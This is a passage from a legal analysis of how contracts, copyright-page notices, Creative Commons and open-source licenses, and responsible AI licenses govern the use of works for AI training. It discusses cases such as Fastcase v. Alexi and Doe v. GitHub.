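The clause binds the publisher, not the developer. If a developer takes the book from a pirate library, the author has only a copyright claim against it, like the authors in Bartz. The clause still helps against a developer in one situation, when the publisher sells a training license for a right that the author kept. The sale gives the developer no valid permission, and the author can sue both companies.

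In 2026 the Guild also responded to reports that people in publishing were pasting unpublished books into consumer chatbots to get summaries or marketing copy. Its clause forbids the publisher to upload the work or the author's personal information to these chatbots without written permission. Even with permission, the publisher must make sure that the chatbot's developer doesn't train on the manuscript, for example by switching off training in the account settings. The clause is one of the few ways a book contract can stop a text from reaching a developer.

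### Notices on copyright pages

In October 2024 Penguin Random House, the largest trade publisher in the world, began printing a sentence on the copyright pages of its books that forbids using them to train AI. Readers have not agreed to this sentence, although it resembles a contract term. The US Supreme Court ruled on a similar notice in 1908. The publisher Bobbs-Merrill had printed a line in the novel *The Castaway* in 1904 saying that dealers had to sell it for a dollar and that a lower price would infringe the copyright. Macy's sold it for 89 cents, and the Court ruled for the store because copyright law gave the publisher no control over later sales and Macy's had made no contract with it.

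Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that this was fair use. If the copyright pages had carried a notice forbidding AI training, buying the books would not have bound Anthropic by contract to follow it.

The second sentence of the Penguin Random House notice reserves the books from the EU's text and data mining exception. It works as an opt-out only if courts accept a printed notice as a valid form of reservation.

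### When the author or artist has already signed the rights away

Many writers have already given up the rights they would need to restrict AI use. Academic journals, for example, commonly require authors to hand over copyright or very broad rights in exchange for publication. When Wiley and Taylor & Francis sold AI developers access to their catalogs, some scholars objected that nobody had asked them. Samberg, a Berkeley librarian, and Hansen, the head of Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that helps authors share their work widely, suspect the publishers were within their rights.

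A default rule that favors writers can do little to protect them if publishers can contract around it. In New York Times v. Tasini (2001), the Supreme Court ruled for freelancers who had sold articles to newspapers and magazines without granting electronic rights, and whose publishers had licensed the articles to databases. Publishers then wrote electronic rights into their freelance contracts, and most freelancers were in no position to refuse. Writers need the same bargaining power to get a clause that reserves AI rights, and the Guild acknowledges that most trade publishers have not yet settled how to handle these rights.

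A traditional major-label contract gives the label ownership of a recording artist's masters, so the label decides whether to license them for training unless the artist negotiated a right to refuse. The song is a separate copyright, often controlled by a music publisher, and a developer seeking permission needs it for both. A 2024 agreement between the union SAG-AFTRA and the major labels requires an artist's consent, and minimum pay, before a label releases a recording with a digital replica of the artist's voice. The consent requirement does not cover training a model on the artist's back catalog. When Universal and Warner settled with the music generators Udio and Suno in late 2025, they said that artists would be able to choose whether to take part.

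### Fastcase v. Alexi

Fastcase runs an online library of court opinions, statutes and regulations. Alexi, a startup in Toronto, used to sell legal research memos. Customers sent in questions, software found relevant passages in court opinions, and staff lawyers checked and finished the memos. In October 2021 Alexi's chief executive, Mark Doble, asked Fastcase for a feed of American case law. The two companies signed a license that December, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

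Fastcase's *Complaint* (2025) quotes the contract's central terms. Alexi could use the data for "internal research purposes" but not for commercial purposes or any purpose "competitive with Fastcase", and it could not sell, license, publish, copy or otherwise distribute any part of it. None of the terms quoted in the public filings mentions AI training. Before the parties signed, Fastcase told Doble that the restrictions ruled out selling the content in bulk or offering it through a traditional legal research product, and Doble replied that this suited Alexi perfectly.

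Alexi was still advertising its in-house research lawyers in August 2023, but its product then changed. In March 2024 Doble wrote on LinkedIn that Alexi was "increasingly a legitimate alternative to incumbent legal research providers". That October an Alexi director demonstrated a chat interface that wrote memos with no lawyer involved. Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database* reports that the director said the model had learned from more than 30 million question-and-answer pairs derived from case law. Fastcase presents this as confirmation that Alexi trained on Fastcase's data. The remark is suggestive, but court opinions are public and Alexi could have found some of them elsewhere.

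Fastcase had meanwhile merged with vLex, another legal research company, and Clio, which makes software for law firms, agreed in June 2025 to buy the combined business for about $1 billion. On October 27 vLex sent Alexi a letter alleging breach. Fastcase waited the 30 days that the contract allowed for a cure, ended the license and sued on November 26 for breach of contract, trademark infringement and misuse of trade secrets. Among other things it wants the court to order the destruction of the trained data and model weights, as LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks* reports. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.)

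Alexi asked for a temporary restraining order to restore its access to daily updates of new opinions. Alexi's *Memo in Support of TRO* (2025) describes the suit as an attempt to pressure Alexi into amending the agreement. According to Proskauer (2025), a law firm that follows the case, the court refused the order on December 18 because the harm Alexi predicted was "too speculative". In refusing the order, the court did not decide who had broken the contract.

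In June 2026 Fastcase and Alexi both asked Judge Richard Leon to rule on the contract without a trial. LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High Stakes Fight* (2026) sets out their two readings. Fastcase says research stops being internal once customers type the questions, get the answers in real time and click through to the full text of opinions inside Alexi's own site. Alexi says that only its own software ever queried the database, on its own servers, and that the contract doesn't contain the word "human". It argues that a new interface did not change the use of the data. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), Alexi also says the two companies offer "fundamentally different services", since Alexi's customers can't search the opinions as they could on Fastcase.

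Neither side's reading fits every term. Fastcase knew that Alexi sold memos for money, so a ban on "commercial purposes" cannot cover every paid product without making the license useless from the first day. The ban on copying cannot cover every copy either, because nobody can load a data feed without copying it. Fastcase has a stronger argument on "competitive", given what Doble wrote on LinkedIn, and on the links to full opinions, which would look like distribution even if Alexi used no AI. Alexi answers that a Fastcase executive gave it permission to display case text and that Fastcase did not object for years.

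Although the complaint treated training as part of the breach, Fastcase (2026) says in a footnote to its June motion that the training "in itself would not be a violation" if only Alexi's team used the resulting tool for research and memos. Even on the licensor's own reading of this license, then, the breach depends on who uses the model after training. This should worry publishers that think an old "internal use" clause keeps their data out of training.

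Another provision could make the restrictions matter less. Alexi says the contract gives any company that acquires Alexi an option to buy Fastcase's entire archive of opinions "with no restrictions". It argues that Clio discovered this while buying vLex, and that the breach letter was meant to get rid of the option. Fastcase replies that its motives don't matter if Alexi breached the contract. Leon heard the motions on July 8, and no ruling has been reported since.

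### How wording decides the outcome

Courts have decided before whether licenses cover technology that came later, and the results have depended on small differences in wording. In Cohen v. Paramount (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that a license to use a song in a film shown "by means of television" did not cover videocassettes. Ten years later, the Second Circuit held that a 1939 license to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in Disney's *Fantasia* did cover video, because a motion picture on tape is still a motion picture. The court put the burden on the party seeking an exception to the ordinary meaning of the words. Under that approach, a data owner who signed a broad license in 2021 that didn't mention AI may be unable to exclude AI uses.

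The table compares a license for "internal use only" with one that deals with each use separately. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

| Use | "Internal use only" | Clause that defines each use |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Arguably allowed if only the licensee's staff use the model | Allows or forbids it by name, with a separate rule for models that only classify or detect patterns |
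| Fine-tuning | Same doubt, and uploading the data to another company's model may not be internal | Names the models and who may use them |
| Retrieval | Turns on whether software that answers customers is doing internal research | Allows or forbids it by name and caps the length of passages shown |
| Displaying full documents | Turns on the meaning of "publish" and "distribute" | States what customers may see |
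| End of the license | The licensee may have to delete the files, but nobody has decided what happens to the model | States whether the licensee must delete search indexes and weights too |

Suppose Fastcase's license had said: "Alexi may use the data for retrieval and may show customers passages of up to 100 words. It may not train or fine-tune any model on the data. When this agreement ends, it must delete the data and any index built from it." Alexi's chat product would then have been lawful, but its links to full opinions would have breached the license. So would training on 30 million pairs drawn from Fastcase's data, whoever used the model. The parties might still have disputed the facts, but they would have had little to argue about over the meaning of "internal".

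Deletion terms are the hardest part of a no-AI-training clause to draft. A contract can easily require a developer to delete a dataset, but deleting the data doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it, and removing one source's influence usually means retraining. A developer will resist a clause that could force it to scrap a model, so the data owner may have to choose between banning training and charging a price that covers permanent use.

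Detailed lists also go out of date. Proskauer's lawyers suggest naming specific uses, including what AI agents may do with the data and whether it may enter their long-term memory, and adding broad functional language to cover technologies not yet invented. They warn that a court may apply a phrase such as "now known or later developed" only to the last item in a list, so its placement matters.

### What developers promise their own customers

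AI developers also sign contracts that cover their own customers' data. Companies that pay for AI tools worry that their documents will be used to train future models, and the main developers now promise not to train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI adopted that rule for its API in March 2023. Consumer accounts have had weaker protection, and users have usually had to find a setting and switch it off to prevent training on their data.

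A developer that promises not to "train" on conversations may still store them, let staff read those that its safety filters flag, or test a new model on them. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button may also let the developer train on the whole exchange, even after opting out. A promise about training also doesn't protect the data from court orders. In May 2025, at the request of the news publishers suing OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order lasted until September.

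Developers can also change a promise not to train on customer data. Anthropic had made a selling point of not training on consumer chats by default. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats from consumer accounts unless the user declined, and would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Users had to choose in order to keep using the service, but the switch in the pop-up window was already set to "on". Business accounts kept their old terms. In August 2023, customers of the video-call company Zoom noticed that its new terms appeared to allow AI training on their calls, and within days Zoom promised not to use calls, chats or shared files for that purpose. A large customer can negotiate an agreement that includes the promise and requires its consent to any change, but a person with a $20 subscription can only accept the new terms or leave.

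In the United States, the main public check on these promises is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its most useful precedent is the 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage app maker that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition it sold to businesses. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The settlement required the company to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had built with them, which costs far more than deleting the photos alone.

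The FTC has also addressed changes to terms after data is collected. In 2023 it settled with the DNA testing company Vitagene, which had expanded the list of companies that might receive customers' data and applied the change to people who had signed up under the old policy. In February 2024 the agency warned that quietly rewriting terms to allow AI training on data already collected could be unfair or deceptive. Under this approach, a pop-up that asks each user to choose is much safer for the developer than a silent edit, even if the choice is preset. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, so a developer mainly risks losing the model and being supervised for years.

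### Library licenses and the research they block

The most detailed no-training clauses are often in the licenses that universities sign, and they expressly forbid many uses that Fastcase's license left in question. Samberg and Hansen analyze one that a commercial publisher proposed for a campus subscription. Its first half forbids the university and its scholars to develop, train or improve any AI tool that people outside the university can use. The second half forbids them to give the content to another party's AI tool, except for research on "limited portions" with a tool that runs in a closed environment, shares nothing and is not trained on the content.

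This clause would have restricted several ordinary research projects. In 2017 chemists trained a tool on about 12,000 papers to suggest conditions for making metal oxides. Under the clause they could have built it but not released it. Scholars studying a century of changing ideas about social class trained Word2Vec on millions of books. Word2Vec turns words into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. The clause would have forbidden the training itself because other people wrote the program. It would also have forbidden a 2023 project that trained an open-source program to pull facts about porous materials out of journal articles. Researchers now routinely begin with a model that somebody else built, so the ban on training other people's software may do more harm than the ban on release.

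Samberg and Hansen object that copyright has never covered the facts in an article. A university subscribes so that its scholars can learn from what they read, and the two regard a ban on tools that learn the same facts as a ban on learning. Schneider and colleagues add that such licenses may leave a researcher with more freedom to use the printed book than the e-book, because fair use applies to the printed copy but the library's contract takes it away for the digital one. In negotiations, Samberg and Hansen remind publishers that they already have to accept this kind of research in Europe, where the EU's exception for scientific research overrides such clauses.

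Publishers can answer that a released model doesn't stay in the university. A commercial developer could download a model that scholars trained on a publisher's entire catalog and never pay for a license. Some models can also reproduce passages of their training text. Income from AI licenses also helps to fund the journals. Versions of both arguments have come up at MIT, where the university's press may want to sell training licenses, some graduates don't want their theses in training sets, and chemists and librarians want to mine other publishers' articles.

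The publishers' answer is persuasive for a large language model that writes prose about the same subjects, but weak for Word2Vec, which outputs numbers, or for a database of chemical properties. A clause that banned the release of tools capable of reproducing the articles would protect subscriptions while still allowing all three projects. Whether a university gets such a clause depends on its size and its willingness to push back. The University of California has negotiated with strong support from its faculty and administration, while a small college may have to accept the publisher's terms. When Schneider and colleagues wrote in July 2026, no pending copyright suit challenged a university's AI training, so the library's subscription contract may be the strictest limit that many American researchers face.

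## Creative Commons and open-source licenses when works are used for training

Many authors and programmers attach a public license to their work, which gives everyone the same permission on the same conditions without negotiation. Creative Commons (CC), a nonprofit, published its first licenses in 2002, and people have since applied them to tens of billions of works, including nearly all of Wikipedia's text. Open-source licenses work similarly for software. Most people who choose these licenses want others to reuse their work and ask for credit in return, and some also require that adapted versions stay free to reuse. AI developers have trained on huge amounts of this material, usually without crediting anyone.

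### What the license terms require

Each Creative Commons license contains one to three of four terms. Attribution (BY) requires users to credit the creator. NonCommercial (NC) permits only noncommercial uses. NoDerivatives (ND) forbids sharing altered versions, and ShareAlike (SA) lets people share altered versions only under the same license or a compatible one.

The terms of Creative Commons and open-source licenses only limit a copyright permission. By their own wording, the licenses do not apply where fair use or the EU's text and data mining exception covers the training. When a developer does need permission, the attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives terms take effect only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, according to Creative Commons' primer on AI training. The noncommercial term applies to every use that needs permission.

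### One photograph, from dataset to output

In 2019 IBM released a dataset of about a million faces, which it hoped would make face recognition work better across skin tones. The pictures came from Flickr, where photographers had posted them under Creative Commons licenses. Some of the photographers were upset to learn from the news that IBM had used their pictures. Creative Commons replied that copyright is not a good tool for protecting privacy or policing research ethics.

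Suppose a company that sells an image generator downloads a photograph posted on Flickr under CC BY-NC-SA. If the training is fair use or the EU exception covers it, the company needs no license to copy the photograph into its dataset or train on it, so it doesn't have to credit the photographer or comply with the noncommercial term.

The EU exception allows people to copy works for analysis but not to distribute the copies, so a company that posts a dataset containing the photograph online still needs the license. It would have to credit the photographer and could not publish the dataset for commercial gain. An American court would consider whether publishing the picture was fair use separately from training, and offering the whole image as a free download would be hard to defend. Many image datasets avoid the problem by listing web addresses and captions instead of pictures.

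Releasing the trained model shares the photograph only if the model contains it. Models sometimes memorize training material and can reproduce it closely, although Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) describes this as generally uncommon. In November 2025 a London judge found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store its training pictures. A week later, in a suit by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that song lyrics OpenAI's models had memorized and could reproduce were infringing copies, and that the TDM exception didn't cover them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites this ruling as evidence that lawsuits over output are running alongside those over training. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, the license terms would apply again to a model that had memorized the ferry photograph, even though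 the training was lawful.

Whether license terms apply to the output depends largely on how close it comes to the original. A new picture of another ferry in similar fog takes only the subject and the mood, which copyright does not protect, so no license term applies. If the generator produces something very close to the photograph, the EU exception does not help the company, because it does not cover output, as Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) point out in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*. The Bartz ruling would help little in the United States, because the plaintiffs had not complained of infringing output. The license terms would then apply to anyone who shares the near-copy, including a user who has never heard of the photographer.

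If no exception covers the training, the company needs permission from the first copy onward, and the terms apply as follows.

| Step | Attribution | Noncommercial | Share-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the photograph into a private dataset | No | Yes | No |
| Publishing the dataset | Yes | Yes | Only if it includes an adapted version of the photograph |
| Training | No | Yes | No |
| Releasing the model | Only if the model contains the photograph | Yes, on a strict reading | Only if the model counts as an adaptation |
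| Sharing a close copy as output | Yes | Yes | Only if the output adapts the photograph |

The noncommercial term gives the photographer the most protection. The company infringes as soon as it copies the picture, whereas a university laboratory could copy it and train on it with no obligations until it published something. The share-alike term protects the photographer much less. Resizing a picture for training does not make it an adaptation, because the licenses allow such changes as technical modifications. A company that keeps its model on its own servers also never shares the model, so it has nothing to release under the same license.

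Creative Commons suggests a cautious reading of each license term for developers who would rather follow the licenses even where the law may not require it. Under this reading, a link to the dataset's source could serve as attribution, and a model trained on share-alike material would carry the same license. Work with noncommercial material would be nonprofit at every stage, and no-derivatives works would be left out of the training set. The organization warns that this probably goes beyond what the law requires. A link to the dataset's source also gives only minimal attribution. The University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI*, a library guide for academics, casts doubt on whether a language model could cite its sources properly, because each sentence it produces results from training on hundreds of thousands of works.

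### Creative Commons' advice to creators

Creative Commons has told creators that its licenses are a poor defense against AI. In *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025), it warned that copyright law often permits training, and that a stricter license might block something the creator wants, such as a translation, without blocking AI. In its April 2026 *Update on CC Signals*, it acknowledged that its license conditions do not apply to AI training in many cases, and that people often interpret a CC license as permission to train.

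In September 2026, Creative Commons published new guidance for licensors. Its announcement, *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, conceded that the earlier advice was written for reuse by people but concluded that it still holds up. Creative Commons advises creators to choose the most flexible license that meets their goals, though some will need a stricter one. According to its *CC License Guidance*, the only way to guarantee that no AI will use a work is not to share it.

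The choice of license matters little where a copyright exception covers the training, but a great deal where none does. If a court decides that a company needed permission to train on a photograph, a CC BY license has already given it, and the company does not have to credit the photographer unless it shares its copies. Under CC BY-NC, the same training would be infringement if it is commercial. A photographer who chooses CC BY therefore gives up a claim that might be worth something. The value of that claim in the United States is still unknown, but the noncommercial term already has more force in the UK, which has no exception for commercial data mining.

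In the EU, a noncommercial Creative Commons license on a photograph is likely to stop a commercial developer from training on it only if the photographer has also opted out of the text and data mining (TDM) exception. Opting out achieves little for a CC BY photograph, because the developer can rely on the license instead. Under the EU's research exception, a university can mine either photograph even if the photographer has opted out.

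Under Creative Commons' trademark policy, a photographer who adds "no AI training" to a CC BY license can no longer present the picture as CC-licensed. Creative Commons argues that people who see the label should be able to rely on the standard terms without checking for extra ones. Similarly, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licenses that discriminate against a field of use, so a license that bans AI training does not qualify.

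### CC signals

In June 2025 Creative Commons proposed CC signals, a separate tool for AI. The holder of a large dataset would choose from a short menu of requests to developers. Every option asked for credit, and a holder could also ask for money or other support for itself, a contribution to the wider pool of free material, or for the resulting model to be open. The signals would be machine-readable and build on the preference standards that internet engineers were developing around robots.txt.

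Creative Commons' *Why CC Signals* (2025) explained that the signals would let people who "want to keep sharing, but with some terms attached" state their expectations even where copyright law does not address the use. Creators who wanted no machine reuse at all did not need a signal. ETCentric's *Creative Commons Introduces New Licensing Platform for AI* quotes Creative Commons' chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir, describing the signals as "a call for a new pact" between people who share data and those who train on it. Developers that declined to join would face no consequences.

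Hundreds of people responded, and many were unhappy. Creative Commons' August 2025 summary, *We Asked, You Answered*, lists the main complaints. Some thought the signals made AI training look legitimate without protecting creators, and many wanted an opt-out. Others saw no point in politely asking developers for something in return, given the evidence that AI companies ignored copyright, licenses and robots.txt. Artists could not tell whether the tool was for them. Creative Commons replied that it had designed this phase for holders of large open datasets, and admitted that this was hard to reconcile with a technical protocol that anyone with a website could use.

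By the following April, Creative Commons had accepted the central objection, that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power". It had assumed that shared norms would guide developers, as they had guided people who reused CC works. But copyright had always backed the norms around CC licenses, and it often provides no such backing when works are used for training.

Creative Commons published its new plan on May 13, 2026. Attribution would become a requirement instead of one of the things a dataset holder could ask for. Creative Commons disputes developers' claim that attribution is impossible in language models and blames its absence on design choices. But for existing systems, it is concentrating on retrieval, where the software can identify which documents it passed to the model. It plans to write guidance and build a demonstration. A requirement in a guidance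 document is not enforceable by itself, so this part of the plan relies on persuasion about as much as the old plan did.

The bigger change was a tool for conditional access, which would let libraries, archives, research repositories and similar institutions set terms for bulk use of their collections in a standard, legally enforceable form. Heavy users might face more conditions, while public interest uses would face none. Creative Commons is also campaigning for AI opt-outs that leave room for research, preservation and education.

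Creative Commons has not settled the legal basis, but contract is the obvious candidate. An archive can require bulk users to accept its terms before downloading, although, as with a forum's terms, these would not bind a developer that gets the same works elsewhere. Existing CC licenses also bar anyone who shares a work from imposing terms that restrict what the next user may do with it, so an archive of other people's CC works could breach their licenses by adding conditions on training. Contract terms would fit better where the archive owns the rights, where the works are out of copyright, or where the terms cover only the speed and volume of automated downloads.

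The tool does not exist yet. Creative Commons' *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals*, from July 2026, reports strong support for legal tools, some dissent and wide disagreement about details. Creative Commons decided to start with a small group of data holders to limit the damage if the experiment went wrong. In November 2026 it was still inviting institutions to take part.

### The objection that this abandons open access

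Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning who has long advocated open content, criticized Creative Commons two days after the May announcement. He wrote that the organization used to help people get access to open content but now helps copyright holders put conditions on content that was open before. He suggested that it might as well join a digital rights management consortium, and said he would prefer it to work on free language models that everyone can use.

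Downes's more practical argument, made in August 2025, is that if developers need agreements for their training data, only commercial companies with licensing deals will be able to train AI, and an open alternative will become impossible. Prices in the licensing market give this some support. A developer that can pay millions of dollars for a publisher's catalog will also be able to meet a library's conditions, while a volunteer project may not.

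Creative Commons does not deny that it is breaking with its past. In April it wrote that some people in the open movement see any attempt to control AI uses outside copyright as a betrayal, while others see it as necessary. It argues that conditional access is sometimes better than no access, because holders of the material are already closing it off. It points to news sites that block bots and so obstruct archiving, to X's paid data access, which shut out researchers, and to the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science research, which now recommends CC BY-NC-ND. It also reports complaints from researchers working with local languages and cultural data that its licenses cannot prevent extractive reuse once content is open.

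Those examples show that some holders are closing their collections, but not that they would reopen them under a better contract. Creative Commons says only that there are early indications of a shrinking commons. The pilots could provide better evidence if institutions that had blocked all machines agree to let some back in. Much also depends on how the organization defines a public interest use. A nonprofit that trains a model and gives it away is doing what Downes wants, but any company could then download the model, and an archive might not regard that as a public interest use. If the exemption covers such projects, most of his practical objection no longer applies, but his objection of principle still does.

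### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022, programmers who use open-source licenses sued over Copilot, an assistant that writes code in response to prompts, and the case is still pending. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary and the largest host of open-source code, developed Copilot with OpenAI. The underlying model was trained on billions of lines of code, including all available public GitHub projects. Much of that code is under licenses that require anyone who copies it to include the author's name, the copyright notice and the license text. The anonymous plaintiffs say that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost word for word without this information.

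The plaintiffs sued under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or license terms. They did not sue for copyright infringement, to which the companies could have raised fair use as a defense. Damages under the DMCA provision start at $2,500 per violation, so a class action on behalf of GitHub's users could have led to very large damages.

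In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim on September 16. The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury, but held that Copilot does not remove anything from an existing copy. By the programmers' own account, it creates new works that never contained the information. The programmers had also argued that the companies stripped out the notices when they copied the code for training. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it, so another plaintiff could still raise it.

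Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief, welcomed the ruling as a win for programmers and internet users in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported the companies, stressed the ruling's limits in *Doe v. Github* (2026), noting that close similarity between two pieces of code can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information.

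Programmers' claims for breach of open-source licenses are still pending in *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc.*, in the Northern District of California. In 2024, Judge Jon Tigar considered six licenses, including the permissive MIT License and three versions of the GNU licenses, which require anyone who distributes adapted code to license it under the same terms. OpenAI argued that the attribution terms were conditions rather than covenants, so the programmers could sue only for copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the company accused of breaking the license had argued the reverse. Tigar thought OpenAI was probably right about the classification but held that it made no difference, because a copyright owner can sue for either infringement or breach of contract when a condition is broken.

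He also ruled that the programmers cannot recover punitive damages or the companies' profits from Copilot. That leaves ordinary contract damages, which looked impossible to calculate in Jacobsen. An order requiring attribution might help them more. The second contract claim is against GitHub alone, for allegedly selling licensed code. Both claims now go back to Tigar, and no court has yet decided whether the companies accepted the licenses or broke them.

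Copyright preemption could still be a problem, but perhaps less of one than it was for Genius. US copyright law gives programmers no general right to credit, so a promise to name the author goes beyond the duty not to copy. Proving a breach may be harder. GitHub offers a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code over about 150 characters, and Tigar's order cites a study which found that Copilot rarely emits memorized code unless the user enters long excerpts very close to the original. The programmers object that users can switch the filter off and that the people who wrote the code have no say.

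### Whether share-alike terms reach a model

Some open-source licenses require more than credit. Under the GNU General Public License, the best-known of the "copyleft" licenses that keep adapted code free, anyone who distributes a program based on the licensed code must release the whole program on the same terms. If a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, a developer that distributes a model trained on such code would have to release the model on those terms too. The same would apply to a model trained on Wikipedia, whose license has a similar rule.

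In November 2023, the U.S. judge in Kadrey v. Meta dismissed as "nonsensical" the idea that Meta's language models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books. The next year, another federal judge in San Francisco let artists pursue a claim that an image model contains copies of their work. Memorization might reconcile the two positions, because a model that stores a recognizable piece of a work contains something the author owns.

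*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if a model contains copies of works, the model itself is an infringing copy, and every download of an open model makes another one. A company that keeps its model private makes far fewer. The paper sees no policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but argues that a strict application of the law would do so. Share-alike duties also fall more heavily on open models, because they usually begin when someone distributes the work. The GNU Affero license, one of the six in the GitHub case, partly closes this gap by covering modified programs that people use over a network, but CC BY-SA has no equivalent provision.

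Even a developer that wanted to comply might not be able to pass the license terms on to users of its model. Copyright requires a human author, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) considers it unlikely that model weights qualify for it, although no court has settled this. If they don't, a developer could put its model under CC BY-SA, but later users would not need the license to copy the weights. The limits of copyleft are not fully settled for software either. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), software lawyers still have no clear answer on whether copyleft extends from one program to another when the two only interact while running, because nobody distributes a combined work.

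Szkalej and Senftleben think the CC community must either accept that copyright exceptions take priority over its licenses, which lets developers in the EU train on share-alike works without any obligation, or reserve the works through the EU opt-out and offer a new license. That license would permit training on condition that the developer shares the model on the same terms. Developers would also have to require their users, through a chain of contracts, to attach those terms to output.

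This could work for a developer that releases a model trained on a few large collections, whose owners could check the model's license. It is much less convincing for output, because the terms stop being passed on as soon as one user posts a picture without them and a stranger copies it. The opt-out also has no counterpart in US law. And because CC licenses are irrevocable, a new license could set terms for future works, but developers could keep relying on the old permission for works already released.

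## Responsible AI licenses and the terms attached to models

AI companies and research groups also write terms of their own, often releasing a model with a list of prohibited uses, such as harassing people or predicting crimes. Companies that sell access to a model usually forbid customers to train a rival on its answers. They all face much the same problems as publishers and forums, because copies reach people who never agreed to the terms and copyright may not cover what the developer wants to control. But the largest developers can afford lawsuits far more easily than most website owners, so their record of suing over their own terms is some evidence of what they think the terms are worth.

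### The parts of a responsible AI license

A responsible AI license (RAIL) permits reuse but includes behavioral-use clauses, which forbid specified uses. The definition from Responsible AI Licenses, the volunteer group that coordinates these licenses, also requires that if people may build on the material, the same clauses apply to whatever they build.

The idea of responsible AI licenses dates from 2018, and *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) made the early case for them. A researcher with a good image recognition model could share it and risk its use for mass surveillance, or keep it private. OpenAI had faced a similar choice with its language model GPT-2 and at first released only a much smaller version. Ethical guidelines were unenforceable and legislation was slow, so Contractor and colleagues proposed writing limits on use into the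 license. The owner could then sue a violator for breach of contract or for infringement.

Many others copied the OpenRAIL-M license, which BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, adapted from its license for that model. The OpenRAIL-M lets anyone copy, change and distribute a model released under it free of charge, and this permission is perpetual and irrevocable. An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses, including exploiting minors, defaming people, giving medical advice and predicting that someone will commit a crime.

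Paragraphs 4 and 5 require anyone who distributes the model, or a model derived from it, to put the restrictions into the agreement with the next user "as an enforceable provision" and to require all users to comply. Redistributors can otherwise use any license they like, according to Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. Offering the model through a website counts as distribution, so a company can't avoid the duty by keeping the model on its own servers, though it can avoid the share-alike duty in a Creative Commons license that way. A model trained on the original's output to perform similarly also counts as a derivative.

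In the names of these licenses, "Open" means that the material can be freely reused apart from the forbidden uses, while "ResearchRAIL" means that it can be used only for research. A letter at the end shows what the license covers: M for a model, S for source code, A for an application and D for data. The forbidden uses also vary. According to Responsible AI Licenses, the version written for the image generator Stable Diffusion dropped two of BigScience's 13 restrictions: the bans on publishing machine-generated content without saying so and on impersonating people without their consent. These omissions are odd because generated images can also be passed off as real or used to impersonate people.

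Most of these licenses govern models, and very few govern datasets. One online RAIL generator offers licenses for models, source code and applications, but not for data. The best-known dataset to carry behavioral-use clauses was Dolma, a collection of text that the Allen Institute for AI published for training language models. The institute later moved it to a license that requires little more than attribution. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, note that this let the institute release the models it trained on Dolma under an ordinary open-source license. A data holder who wants behavioral-use clauses to follow the data into every model would make the data less attractive to developers who want to release their models freely.

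### One forbidden use, followed down the chain

BigScience's list of prohibited uses forbids using BLOOM "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Suppose a startup downloads BLOOM, fine-tunes it to answer questions about appointments and sells access to clinics. One clinic then invites patients to paste in their blood test results and ask what they mean.

The startup, first in the chain, took the model from a public page and may never have clicked anything, so a contract claim against it raises the same question of notice as browsewrap terms do. But it would have trouble denying that it knew of the license, since it would rely on that license to justify copying BLOOM.

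The clinic has never dealt with BigScience. If the startup forgot to put the restrictions in its customer agreement, the startup has broken its license, but the clinic has not promised anyone that it would follow them. BigScience could complain only to the startup, which gave no medical advice itself.

If the startup did include the restrictions, the clinic is in breach, but it is unclear who can enforce them. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell points out that the license obliges the startup to make the restrictions enforceable, which is different from obliging it to enforce them. A startup has little reason to sue a paying customer. BigScience and a patient who was misled are not parties to the customer agreement. They could argue that the agreement was meant to benefit them, and Mitchell compares this to the Software Freedom Conservancy's suit against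 the television maker Vizio, in which the nonprofit claims the right to enforce an open-source license because it bought Vizio televisions. He thinks the license should settle the point explicitly. He also can't tell whether a duty to "require" users to comply means warning them, threatening them or suing them, and says he could argue it both ways.

The chain can also break without deliberate wrongdoing. Henderson and Lemley report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that researchers regularly re-upload other people's models under different licenses. A second clinic that finds the startup's model under a plain open-source license has no reason to suspect a ban on medical advice.

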